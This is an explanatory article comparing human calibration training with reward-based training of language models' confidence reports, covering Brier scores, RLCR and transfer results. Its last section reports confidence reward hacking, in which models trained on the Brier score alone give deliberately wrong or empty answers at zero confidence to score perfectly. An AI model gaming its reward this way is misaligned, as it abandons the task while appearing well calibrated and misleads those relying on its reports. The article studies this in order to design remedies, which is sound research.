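# How human calibration training differs from optimizing the self-reports of AI models

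## What happens in human calibration training, and what happens when a model's self-reports are optimized?

In calibration training, people practice putting numbers on their own uncertainty. A trainee answers questions, states the probability that each answer is right, and then learns how those probabilities compare with the share of answers that were right. Psychologists have run such exercises since the 1950s, mainly because untrained people tend to be overconfident, and companies now sell them as short courses to professionals such as intelligence analysts.

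Language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary text, have a similar fault. They often sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Researchers have begun to train against this by rewarding models for accurate self-reports. A self-report is anything a model says about its own answer or behavior, such as the probability that it is right or a written account of what it did. This training has less in common with human calibration training than the shared vocabulary suggests. The fact that overconfident people improve with feedback is therefore some evidence that models will too, but weaker evidence than it may seem.

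### Calibration and discrimination

A stated confidence is the probability of being correct that a person or model puts into words or numbers. A single stated confidence is almost impossible to fault. If someone gives 70% to a claim that turns out to be false, that is no evidence of a mistake, since three in ten such claims should be false. Calibration can be judged only over the long run. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, call a judge calibrated if, among all the propositions to which the judge assigns a given probability, the share that is true equals that probability. They give the extreme example of a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which 25 are true. No single assessment can be refuted, but the set is plainly wrong. A judge is overconfident when too few of the claims are true and underconfident when too many are.

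A calibration curve is the usual way to show this. The experimenter collects many answers with their stated probabilities, sorts them into bands (such as 0.60 to 0.69), and plots the share correct in each band against the band's average stated probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the person is calibrated and below it if the person is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. An ECE of zero is perfect. Because ECE has no sign, a value of 0.20 may mean overconfidence or underconfidence.

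Confidence reports should have good discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, use an example from Liberman and Tversky to show that good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is almost perfectly calibrated, but the estimate doesn't help parents predict whether they will have a boy or a girl.

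A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Ann states 60% for every answer, so her ECE is 0 and her AUROC is 0.5. Ben states 95% for the six right answers and 85% for the four wrong ones, so his ECE is 0.37 and his AUROC is 1. Ben is badly overconfident, but this is easy to correct, because anyone who knows his habits can read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". Relabelling Ann's numbers can't show which of her answers to trust, because she gives them all the same confidence.

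The same split appears in language models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of extracting confidence from one model's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability that the model assigned to the words of its own answer had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A simple classifier applied to the model's final internal layer had a far better ECE, 0.10, but an AUROC of 0.55, hardly above chance. A report that a model is "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete without its AUROC.

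### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, can be used to grade stated confidence. Each answer's score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always right and always certain scores 0, and someone who guesses between two options and says 50% scores 0.25.

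If a person gives ten answers at 80% confidence and six are right, each right answer receives a penalty of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one a penalty of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.24 + 2.56 = 2.80, and the average is 0.28. If the person had put 60% on the same ten answers, the penalty would have been 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.24. The score improves only because the confidence now matches the accuracy, since the answers are the same.

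The improvement in the example holds generally. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the reporter states *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Once the answer is fixed, the reporter controls only the last term, which is zero exactly when *q* = *p*. A scoring formula is called a proper scoring rule if its expected score is best when the reporter states the true probability. Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test, such as the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without the square. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, that formula gives an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so it rewards exaggeration.

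(There is a wrinkle in "true probability", which Damani and colleagues note. Once an answer exists it is simply right or wrong. The uncertainty belongs to a reporter with limited information or computing power, who cannot tell which.)

The score also rewards discrimination, which means sorting answers into groups with different hit rates. Following the meteorologist Allan Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues split the score into a term that depends on the overall share of right answers, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting. In the example above, the 80% reporter's 0.28 is 0.24 from the hit rate plus 0.04 for miscalibration, with no credit for sorting. Suppose the reporter instead puts 80% on five of the ten answers and gets four right, and puts 40% on the other five and gets two right. Calibration is again perfect, and a 0.04 credit for sorting lowers the score to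 0.20. Earning that credit requires knowing something about the individual answers, which general advice to be less confident can't supply.

### A session of human training

In the classic programme, described in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), the trainee answers 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, or whether Rome or Tokyo is farther from Melbourne. For each question, the trainee picks an answer and writes down the probability that it is correct, from 0.50 to 1.0. The scale starts at 0.50 because a pure guess between two options is right half the time. Some of the same people took a follow-up test, described in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), with instructions that defined a response of 0.6 as about six chances in ten of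 being correct.

After the 200 questions, the experimenters plot the trainee's calibration curve and compute a few scores, including the Brier score and a measure of overconfidence. They discuss these results with the trainee for five to ten minutes. The trainee then does another session of 200 questions. The longer version of the programme has eleven sessions, and the shorter version has three.

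Stone and Opel call the summary "performance feedback", meaning information about the overall quality of one's judgments. They distinguish it from outcome feedback, which reveals whether a particular answer was right, and from environmental feedback, which is information about the subject itself (for example, that a high fever goes with pneumonia). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees got only performance feedback. Nobody told them the correct answer to any question, so they did not learn geography from the training.

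Suppose the summary shows that a trainee said 90% forty times and was right thirty times. This is typical of beginners. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that usually about 75% of answers given at 90% confidence are correct. In the next session, the trainee can correct for this by saying 75% whenever they would previously have said 90%. Koriat and colleagues describe confidence as the product of two steps, an inner feeling of doubt and a translation of that feeling into a number. Since almost all of the improvement in the training programme followed the first round of feedback, they suggest that the trainees had learned to make simple adjustments in the translation. They did not think translation fully explained overconfidence, because asking people to write down reasons for and against the possible answers also improved calibration, without any feedback.

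Current courses combine both remedies. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, studied a commercial course that 70 Canadian analysts took online in three to four hours. Its six video modules contain six tests with 200 questions in total. Half are true-or-false statements, and half require a range that has a 90% chance of containing some quantity, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each test, the analysts saw the correct answers and a summary of their performance. They also practised a short routine to use before settling on a number. They made a first estimate, compared a bet on it with a bet on a game of known odds, assumed the estimate was wrong and explained why, then corrected for any bias that earlier tests had revealed.

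In both versions the trainee does the correcting. The score and the curve are things to read and think about.

### Reinforcement learning on answers and confidence

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward comes from a grader, which may be an answer key, a test suite, a human rater or another model. The standard method for training models to reason, here called accuracy-only training, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution.

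Calibration-reward training makes the reward depend on both the answer's correctness and the model's stated confidence. The main example is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues applied to Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion weights. The researchers prompt the model to reason about the question, give an answer, discuss where that answer might be wrong, and end with a confidence between 0 and 1. For each question, the training program samples 32 responses. Because sampling is partly random, the responses differ in their reasoning, their stated confidence, and often their answers. A grader then checks each answer, using an exact match with the answer key for HotpotQA and a program that compares expressions for mathematics.

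Each response then receives the reward

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and *q* is the stated confidence. It is the accuracy-only reward minus the Brier score. (A separate reward encourages the model to keep to the required layout.) Four cases show how it works:

| Response | Accuracy-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, at 90% | 1 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
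| Right, at 20% | 1 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| Wrong, at 20% | 0 | 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 |
| Wrong, at 90% | 0 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |

The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same question. If these four responses were the whole group, the average would be about 0.13. The update makes responses like the two right answers, which scored above the average, more probable, especially the confident one. It makes responses like the two wrong answers, which scored below it, less probable, and it pushes five to six times as hard against the confident error as against the doubtful one. Accuracy-only training would push equally hard against both errors. The update applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, the answer and the number. The program then samples responses to new questions from the slightly altered model and repeats the process.

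A model that could answer nearly every question in HotpotQA would learn little about doubt from it, so Damani and colleagues modified the dataset. Each question now comes with eight paragraphs. In the original dataset, two paragraphs contain the facts needed to answer each question. The modified version keeps both for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. One pass through 20,000 training questions, with 32 responses to each, produces 640,000 graded responses.

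On average, the two halves of the reward do not conflict. With the symbols used earlier, the expected reward for an answer that has probability *p* of being right is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². Whatever the answer, the best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*², so answers more likely to be right get a higher reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.32 for stating 80%. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its actual probability of being correct. Some other proper scoring rules do not ensure that the answer most likely to be correct gets the highest reward, and under them a hopeless answer can score better than an honest attempt.

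Calibration can only be measured over a set of answers, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score can also provide that reward. Honest probabilities earn the best score on average, so the training program doesn't need to compute a calibration curve.

### The argument from precedent

In its strongest form, the argument is that if people can become better calibrated despite fatigue, vanity and only 200 or so questions an hour, a model should do at least as well. Overconfidence is widespread among people, but a few hours of the right feedback reduce it. Weather forecasters, who state probabilities daily and soon learn what the weather did, are well calibrated with little need for such training. In both cases, people repeatedly compare their stated confidence with outcomes. A training run can make that comparison for every response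 a model produces, and it can use a reward that is highest on average when the model reports its confidence honestly. The mathematics of proper scoring holds for anything that maximizes its expected score, and reinforcement learning comes closer to that description than a human volunteer does.

The comparison between human and model training is more than a loose analogy, because RLCR subtracts from its reward the same Brier score that appeared on the trainees' feedback sheets. The human evidence also shows that poor calibration can be a fault of expression, which practice can correct without any new knowledge of the subject.

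But the argument holds only if whatever made people improve is also present in model training, and comparing the two kinds of training makes that doubtful.

| | Human calibration session | Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How the trainee turns a feeling of doubt into a number, and perhaps how the trainee weighs evidence | The weights that produce the reasoning, the answer and the number |
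| What the learner sees | A curve and a few scores for about 200 answers, with a conversation about them | No summary; the score of each response acts only through the change in weights |
| Why it improves | The trainee understands the pattern of errors and allows for it | Responses that score above average become more probable |
| Who judges | Experimenters who know the correct answers | An answer key or checking program in RLCR; elsewhere a test suite, a human rater or another model |
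| How much feedback | 200 answers per session, 2,200 over eleven sessions | 640,000 graded responses in one run by Damani and colleagues |

The most visible difference is that the model received nearly 300 times as much feedback. This seems to favour models, but people needed so little feedback that it is not obvious what the hundreds of thousands of extra examples add.

Optimization can also exploit the scoring rule or the grader. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees received the Brier score as feedback, and gaming it would have defeated their purpose in training. In reinforcement learning, the update depends only on the score, so any response that scores well becomes more probable, whether it does so through honest calibration, a quirk of the formula or fooling the grader. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called reward hacking.

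People also have egos and careers to protect, and models do not. An expert may overclaim to look competent, and an analyst may hedge to escape blame. Calibration training has to work against these motives in people, so models should be easier to calibrate, unless their training creates a similar pressure to sound sure.

The remaining difference is where the stated confidence comes from. In Koriat and colleagues' account of human training, people already have a feeling of doubt that tracks the truth to some extent, and training improves how they translate it into a probability. A model's internal uncertainty can be measured from the probabilities of the words it produces, its activations, and how much repeated samples disagree, but the reward formula doesn't require its stated confidence to come from that uncertainty. A model could score well by learning which kinds of question it tends to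 get wrong, as an outsider could from its test results. The evidence on human training doesn't fully fit this contrast, though. Kelly and Mandel concluded that their course had made analysts less confident in general and had not improved their ability to monitor their own knowledge. On true-or-false questions, where the analysts were already underconfident, the course made them more underconfident.

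## Does far more feedback make models easier to calibrate than people?

In the human studies, people stop improving long before they run out of feedback, so getting hundreds of times more feedback probably doesn't by itself help a model much. Models do learn something in training that most human trainees did not, but this is more likely due to the kind of feedback they get and the variety of the questions.

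### How little feedback people need

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran an eleven-session training programme in which almost all the learning followed the first round of feedback. They then ran a second experiment with only three sessions and found the same pattern. The comparison is rough, but the extra 1,600 answers in the longer programme (2,200 against 600) seem to have added little. About a third of the trainees already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training.

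The trainees' calibration improved modestly. Among the twelve for whom Koriat and colleagues give figures, average overconfidence (mean confidence minus the share of right answers) fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. The miscalibration part of their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the share of right answers, fell from 0.015 to 0.005. Taking square roots, we get a typical gap of about 12 percentage points before training and about 7 after.

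Koriat and colleagues improved people's calibration without feedback, by about as much as a long course of feedback does. In their experiment, people answered ten questions in the ordinary way, then ten more for which they first wrote down reasons for and against each option, taking about three minutes a question. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. In a follow-up experiment, calibration improved significantly among people who wrote one reason against their chosen answer, but not among people who wrote one reason in its favour. If half an hour of writing down reasons works about as well as a long course of feedback, a shortage of feedback is probably not what limits people's calibration.

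Short courses can also help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging independent estimates and common biases. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's.

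Practice helped too, largely independently of the training, and this is the best human evidence that more feedback improves calibration. But forecasters chose which questions to answer, so those who practised most may also have been the most motivated. Practice at forecasting politics also teaches people about politics, which can improve their Brier scores even if their calibration stays the same.

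The course that Kelly and Mandel studied greatly improved the intelligence analysts' calibration on 90% ranges. The effect size was 1.05, so the average improvement was about as large as the spread of individual changes. On true-or-false statements, calibration got slightly but not significantly worse, and underconfidence rose, with an effect size of 0.37. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not easily explain why one task improved and the other did not.

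### What people learn from it

Different kinds of feedback improve different skills. Stone and Opel trained people to make judgments about art history, giving one group performance feedback and another environmental feedback, which was information about art history. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but left discrimination unchanged, while environmental feedback improved discrimination but made people more overconfident.

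An earlier experiment by Benson and Önkal (1992), which Stone and Opel describe, used forecasts of football games. One group received feedback on their calibration and improved, mainly by becoming less overconfident. Another received feedback on their discrimination and did not improve on any measure. This is not surprising. A poor discrimination score tells a forecaster that the games given 80% turned out much like the games given 60%, but it doesn't tell them which games to move. (A 1988 study by Sharp and colleagues found the opposite, an effect on discrimination and none on calibration. Stone and Opel suspect an artefact, since the feedback may have led people to use a wider range of numbers, which raises the discrimination score by itself.)

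A later test of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees shows how much people can improve their calibration by lowering their confidence in general. Between three months and a year after training, fifteen of them answered 500 questions, half easy and half hard. They were better calibrated than twelve untrained people, with a miscalibration term of 0.0055 against 0.0118. The trainees claimed certainty for 10% of their answers and were right on 96% of those, while the untrained group claimed it for 22% and were right on 85%.

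But the trainees were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured how much a person's average confidence rose from the hard questions to the easy ones, then divided that by how much their accuracy rose. A perfect judge scores 1, and someone who is equally confident on hard and easy questions scores 0. The untrained people averaged 0.37 and the trainees 0.30, a difference that was not statistically significant. A score of 0.30 means that confidence rises by six percentage points when accuracy rises by twenty.

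So the trainees may have been well calibrated partly by luck. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trainees would be best calibrated on a test where they got about 63% right. They got 67% right both at the end of their training and on the new test. Someone who has learned to subtract ten points from every confidence rating will look well calibrated as long as the questions stay about as hard as those in training.

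It would also help explain why the training transferred so poorly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. As Koriat and colleagues point out, the improvement did not carry over to tasks with the same probability scale but different content, so the trainees can't simply have learned what the numbers mean. Among Kelly and Mandel's analysts, improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other (the correlation was −0.06), even though both tasks asked about city populations.

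### What RLCR achieved

The main model experiment is the RLCR run from the previous section. Damani and colleagues compared the RLCR-trained model with the same model before training and with a version trained only for accuracy. They tested all three on new HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics.

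| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy-only training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated miscalibration and was about as accurate as accuracy-only training. On the unfamiliar datasets, RLCR roughly halved the model's calibration error compared with before training, while accuracy-only training increased it.

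The accuracy-only model got 37% of its HotpotQA answers wrong, and its ECE was also 0.37 because it gave a confidence near 100% almost every time. It had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers added a request for a confidence figure after its answer. Its ECE was lower than the untrained model's only because it got more answers right.

The size of RLCR's improvement is weak evidence that models are easier to calibrate than people, because the model started out much worse calibrated and so had far more room to improve. The untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's later test had a miscalibration term of 0.0118, which corresponds to an ECE of at most about 0.11. The untrained model's ECE was 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 elsewhere. Part of this gap comes from the format. People chose between two options and rated their confidence on a scale that started at 50%, so they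 couldn't be as badly miscalibrated as a model that names an obscure scientist and claims 95% confidence.

A lot of feedback did not guarantee good calibration either. Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE on HotpotQA of 0.38 after accuracy-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. Qwen3-8B went from 0.36 to only 0.23, so it remained badly calibrated on the kind of question it had practised. For both models, AUROC on HotpotQA reached only 0.58.

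### Do models only learn to lower their numbers?

A model can reach an ECE of 0.03 by learning very little. If the accuracy-only model had replaced "100%" with "63%" on every answer, its ECE on HotpotQA would have been close to zero. People seem to make the same kind of adjustment, but the model's confidence would still have been useless for telling which answers to trust.

The RLCR model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, and its stated confidence varies widely from question to question, with many answers between 40% and 80%. So the model learned something about discrimination, which performance feedback did not teach the people in Stone and Opel's experiment.

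Most of the improvement in the RLCR model's Brier score nevertheless came from the simpler change of matching its overall confidence to its accuracy. The model got 62.1% of answers right, so stating 62.1% every time would give a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. The accuracy-only model scored 0.37 and the RLCR model 0.21. Stating the same confidence every time would therefore have achieved about 0.135 of the 0.16 improvement, leaving about 0.025 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

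Discrimination was better where the reasons for doubt were visible. The RLCR model's AUROC was 0.80 on test questions from the modified HotpotQA, where some or all of the necessary paragraphs are often missing. One such question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the paragraphs supplied list his films but not his nationality. The RLCR model guessed that he was French with 40% confidence, noting that the text mentioned French and Italian films but didn't settle the question. The accuracy-only model answered that he was American and expressed no doubt in its reasoning. A model can learn to notice a missing paragraph without deep knowledge of its own abilities.

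One variant of the training reproduced the human result almost exactly. Damani and colleagues took the model that had finished accuracy-only training and used the Brier score as the reward to train only its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence, not its reasoning or answers. The ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, the same as the model would have got by stating its average hit rate every time.

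After feedback on its confidence alone, this model, like the human trainees, had lowered its confidence without learning much about which answers were wrong. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for accuracy may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may reinforce each other.

The model also benefited less than people from a simple instruction to consider how it might be wrong. When Damani and colleagues gave the accuracy-only model the same prompt as RLCR, which asks for a discussion of uncertainty before the number, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the unfamiliar datasets. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. The reward therefore improved the model's calibration far more than the advice did, whereas for the people who listed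 reasons, advice alone worked about as well as training.

### Transfer to unfamiliar questions

The model trained with RLCR ranked its answers about as well on unfamiliar datasets (average AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but its calibration was much worse, with ECE rising from 0.03 to 0.21. The results for each dataset, ordered from easiest to hardest for the trained model, suggest why.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after RLCR | AUROC after RLCR |
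|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Calibration is best on TriviaQA, where the model gets 61% right, about the same as on HotpotQA. The largest calibration errors are on the easiest dataset, CommonsenseQA, and the hardest, SimpleQA. The model gets 91% right on CommonsenseQA, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so most of the error there must be underconfidence. It gets only 12% right on SimpleQA, so most of the error there must be overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the same pattern in people, who tend to be underconfident on easy questions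 and overconfident on hard ones.

The measure of sensitivity to difficulty used for the human trainees can also be estimated for the model. If its error on each of these two datasets is either all overconfidence or all underconfidence, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. Its confidence was then 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy was 79 points higher, a ratio of about 0.2. The human trainees scored 0.30. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from easy and hard questions of the same types and the model's from two very different datasets. The trainees had seen only a few calibration curves, while the model's training used 640,000 graded responses, but the comparison gives no sign that the extra feedback freed the model from the trainees' main weakness, which was adjusting confidence too little for difficulty.

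The RLCR model adjusts its confidence on unfamiliar material, but not by enough. Its average Brier score on the six unfamiliar datasets was 0.21, better than the roughly 0.25 a forecaster would get by stating its overall average accuracy of 56% for every question. But a forecaster who knew what share of each dataset the model would get right, and stated that share for every question in it, would do better still, at about 0.17. The model clearly beat this second forecaster only on TriviaQA.

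The CommonsenseQA result is the clearest failure, because the untrained model's ECE there was 0.00. That low error was probably partly luck. Damani and colleagues make this point about the accuracy-only model, which had an ECE of 0.09 on the same dataset because its stated confidence was close to 100% everywhere and it happened to be right 91% of the time. Still, anyone who relied on the RLCR model's stated confidence for these questions would have been misled about how accurate its answers were. Kelly and Mandel's course similarly worsened calibration when it made underconfident analysts less confident.

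Training on mathematics gave similar results. Damani and colleagues ran RLCR on 15,000 problems, producing another 480,000 graded responses. Compared with accuracy-only training on the same problems, RLCR reduced average ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on five other datasets. Average AUROC on those five was only 0.60.

### Transfer to a different question about confidence

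Calibration training in people often fails to carry over when the form of the judgment changes, even if the subject matter stays the same. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested for the same limit in models using two tasks. In one, the model answers a question and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it is given two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If both tasks draw on the same underlying sense of certainty, training on either should help with the other.

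They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. To create the examples, they sampled ten answers to each question, counted how many matched the most common one, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For example, if answers with eight matches out of ten were right only 35% of the time, the model learned to write the most common answer with a confidence of about 0.35. For the other task, the model learned to choose the question on which its sampled answers agreed more.

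The training sets were small: 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, 2,000 school mathematics problems and 800 trivia questions. But the gains within each subject were large. After training on the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on new ones fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting error was unusually high partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which made the remaining set harder. Accuracy barely changed, so the better discrimination did not come from better answers.

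Steyvers and colleagues then took a model trained on all three subjects and tested it on questions about common misconceptions, medicine and law. AUROC on single questions rose modestly, from 0.67 to 0.73 on misconceptions, from 0.71 to 0.75 on medicine and from 0.58 to 0.63 on law, though the change on law was not statistically significant. Calibration improved on medicine and law but worsened on misconceptions, where the model had been fairly well calibrated to begin with and the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

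Training on single questions barely improved the model's comparisons. Before training, the model picked the question it answered more consistently in 59%, 67% and 55% of pairs from the three new subjects. Afterward, it did so in 57%, 67% and 50%. The only improvement was in medicine, where it became better at picking the question it got right. Training on comparisons did not improve discrimination on single questions either. The model seems to have learned two separate skills, much as Kelly and Mandel's analysts improved on ranges but not on true-or-false statements.

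Training on both tasks together worked better. The average ECE on the three new subjects fell from 0.22 to 0.19 with training on single questions alone, and to 0.14 with training on both tasks. Comparisons improved too, to 71%, 78% and 71%. Joint training also used more examples, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since training on comparisons alone had not helped the model rate single answers.

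Combining tasks helped less consistently in the second model, Llama-3.1-70B. Joint training improved the model's discrimination on single questions, but on comparisons it did no better than training on comparisons alone.

### Quantity or kind?

A person learns more from each piece of feedback than a model does, because anyone who understands the pattern in a summary can correct for it at once. People can even learn from other people's errors. In their later test, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also assessed eight researchers who had studied overconfidence, including themselves. The researchers had overcorrected and were underconfident by about seven points on average, but they scored 0.60 on sensitivity to difficulty, twice as high as the trainees. They also knew more of the answers, so their expertise in calibration may not fully explain the higher score.

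A model trained with RLCR has to learn through many small changes to its weights what a person can read off a chart. Damani and colleagues report that the calibration reward rose smoothly during training instead of jumping after the first feedback. Much of the extra feedback therefore makes up for a less efficient way of learning.

But each of the model's rewards also depends on whether a particular answer was right, which is feedback that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees never received. Over thousands of questions, the model can learn what tends to go with wrong answers, such as a missing paragraph. Training thus corrects general overconfidence and also provides something like environmental feedback, which improved discrimination in Stone and Opel's experiment. The model's better discrimination may therefore be due as much to the kind of feedback as to the amount.

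More feedback could still help a model learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Kelly and Mandel's analysts saw the correct answers but showed no sign of monitoring their knowledge better. They had little chance to find such patterns in 200 questions spread over many topics, while a model that has attempted 20,000 questions has a much better chance. This is the most plausible advantage of having so much more feedback, and it helps most with questions that resemble the ones in training.

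Variety seems to matter more than volume for transfer. All 640,000 graded responses in RLCR's main run came from a single dataset, and the ECE on unfamiliar material was 0.21. Steyvers and colleagues used 4,800 questions from three subjects, with ten sampled answers to each, and reached 0.19 on their own unfamiliar datasets before adding the second task. The models, tests and training methods differ, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but a much smaller set of examples can bring a model to a similar level. When Steyvers and colleagues trained on comparisons from only one subject, the skill carried over less reliably than when they used all three.

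Models get far more feedback in training than people do, but this gives them only a modest advantage. It can make a model very well calibrated on familiar kinds of question and can teach it some discrimination, which people rarely gain from performance feedback. Like people, though, models are still limited in how well they transfer these gains to unfamiliar kinds of question. A developer adding another half a million graded answers would probably gain more from covering new subjects, difficulty levels and ways of asking about confidence than from adding more questions like the ones the model has already seen.

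## Can a scoring rule that works for people be exploited by an optimized model?

An optimized model can exploit such a rule if it chooses its answer as well as its confidence. A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence in an answer that has already been chosen, but it need not favour a good answer over a bad one. In some experiments, models trained on such rules stopped answering questions and were still perfectly calibrated. This is a real and harmful difference from human training, but it is avoidable for questions with an answer key, because a simple condition on the reward removes the incentive to fail. The incentive is harder to remove when a model forecasts events that it can influence.

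### Why rewarding honest confidence is not enough

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model honestly states *p*, the expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), or −*p*(1 − *p*) when written as a reward. This reward is lowest, at −0.25, when *p* is 0.5, and rises to 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore earns as much as one that is certain to be right, as long as the model states zero confidence in it. On a hard question, where the model usually can't produce an answer that is sure to be right, it can always get the maximum reward by giving one that is sure to be wrong. For example, it can answer "banana" with 0% confidence to a question about an actor's nationality and earn a perfect Brier score.

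Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees could not have used this trick, because they chose between two options on a scale that started at 50%. Someone who picked the option they thought was wrong would have had an expected penalty of at least 0.25, no better than a blind guess. Even on a scale from 0 to 100%, putting 10% on one of two options would mean the same as putting 90% on the other. The trick works only on open questions, where someone can give an answer that is sure to be wrong without hinting at the right one.

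Language models often face open questions, such as those in HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues took their model trained only for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier score as the whole reward, its accuracy on that dataset fell from 63% to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. Its AUROC was undefined because it gave no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

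Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, saw the same collapse on four sets of questions, where a model trained on the Brier score alone got fewer than one answer in a thousand right. They call this confidence reward hacking. The model answers wrongly on purpose and states low confidence, because this scores better than an honest attempt. The model needn't have planned this, since training reinforces giving up whenever it happens to score well.

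One remedy is to stop the score from rewarding changes to the answer. Damani and colleagues did this in the variant that trained only the discussion of uncertainty and the confidence, and accuracy stayed at 62%. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to an answer that the model has already written. It takes the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100, calculates the Brier penalty for each figure, and adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. A worse answer can't improve the score, because the answer is fixed before the scoring starts. On HotpotQA, this cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.04, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.63 to 0.42. The drawback is losing whatever RLCR gains from training the answer and the confidence together.

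### How much a right answer has to earn

RLCR takes the other route and rewards correct answers alongside calibration. Whether this is enough depends on the weight given to each. Let a right answer earn 1, and multiply the Brier penalty by a number *k*:

*R* = *c* − *k*(*q* − *c*)²,

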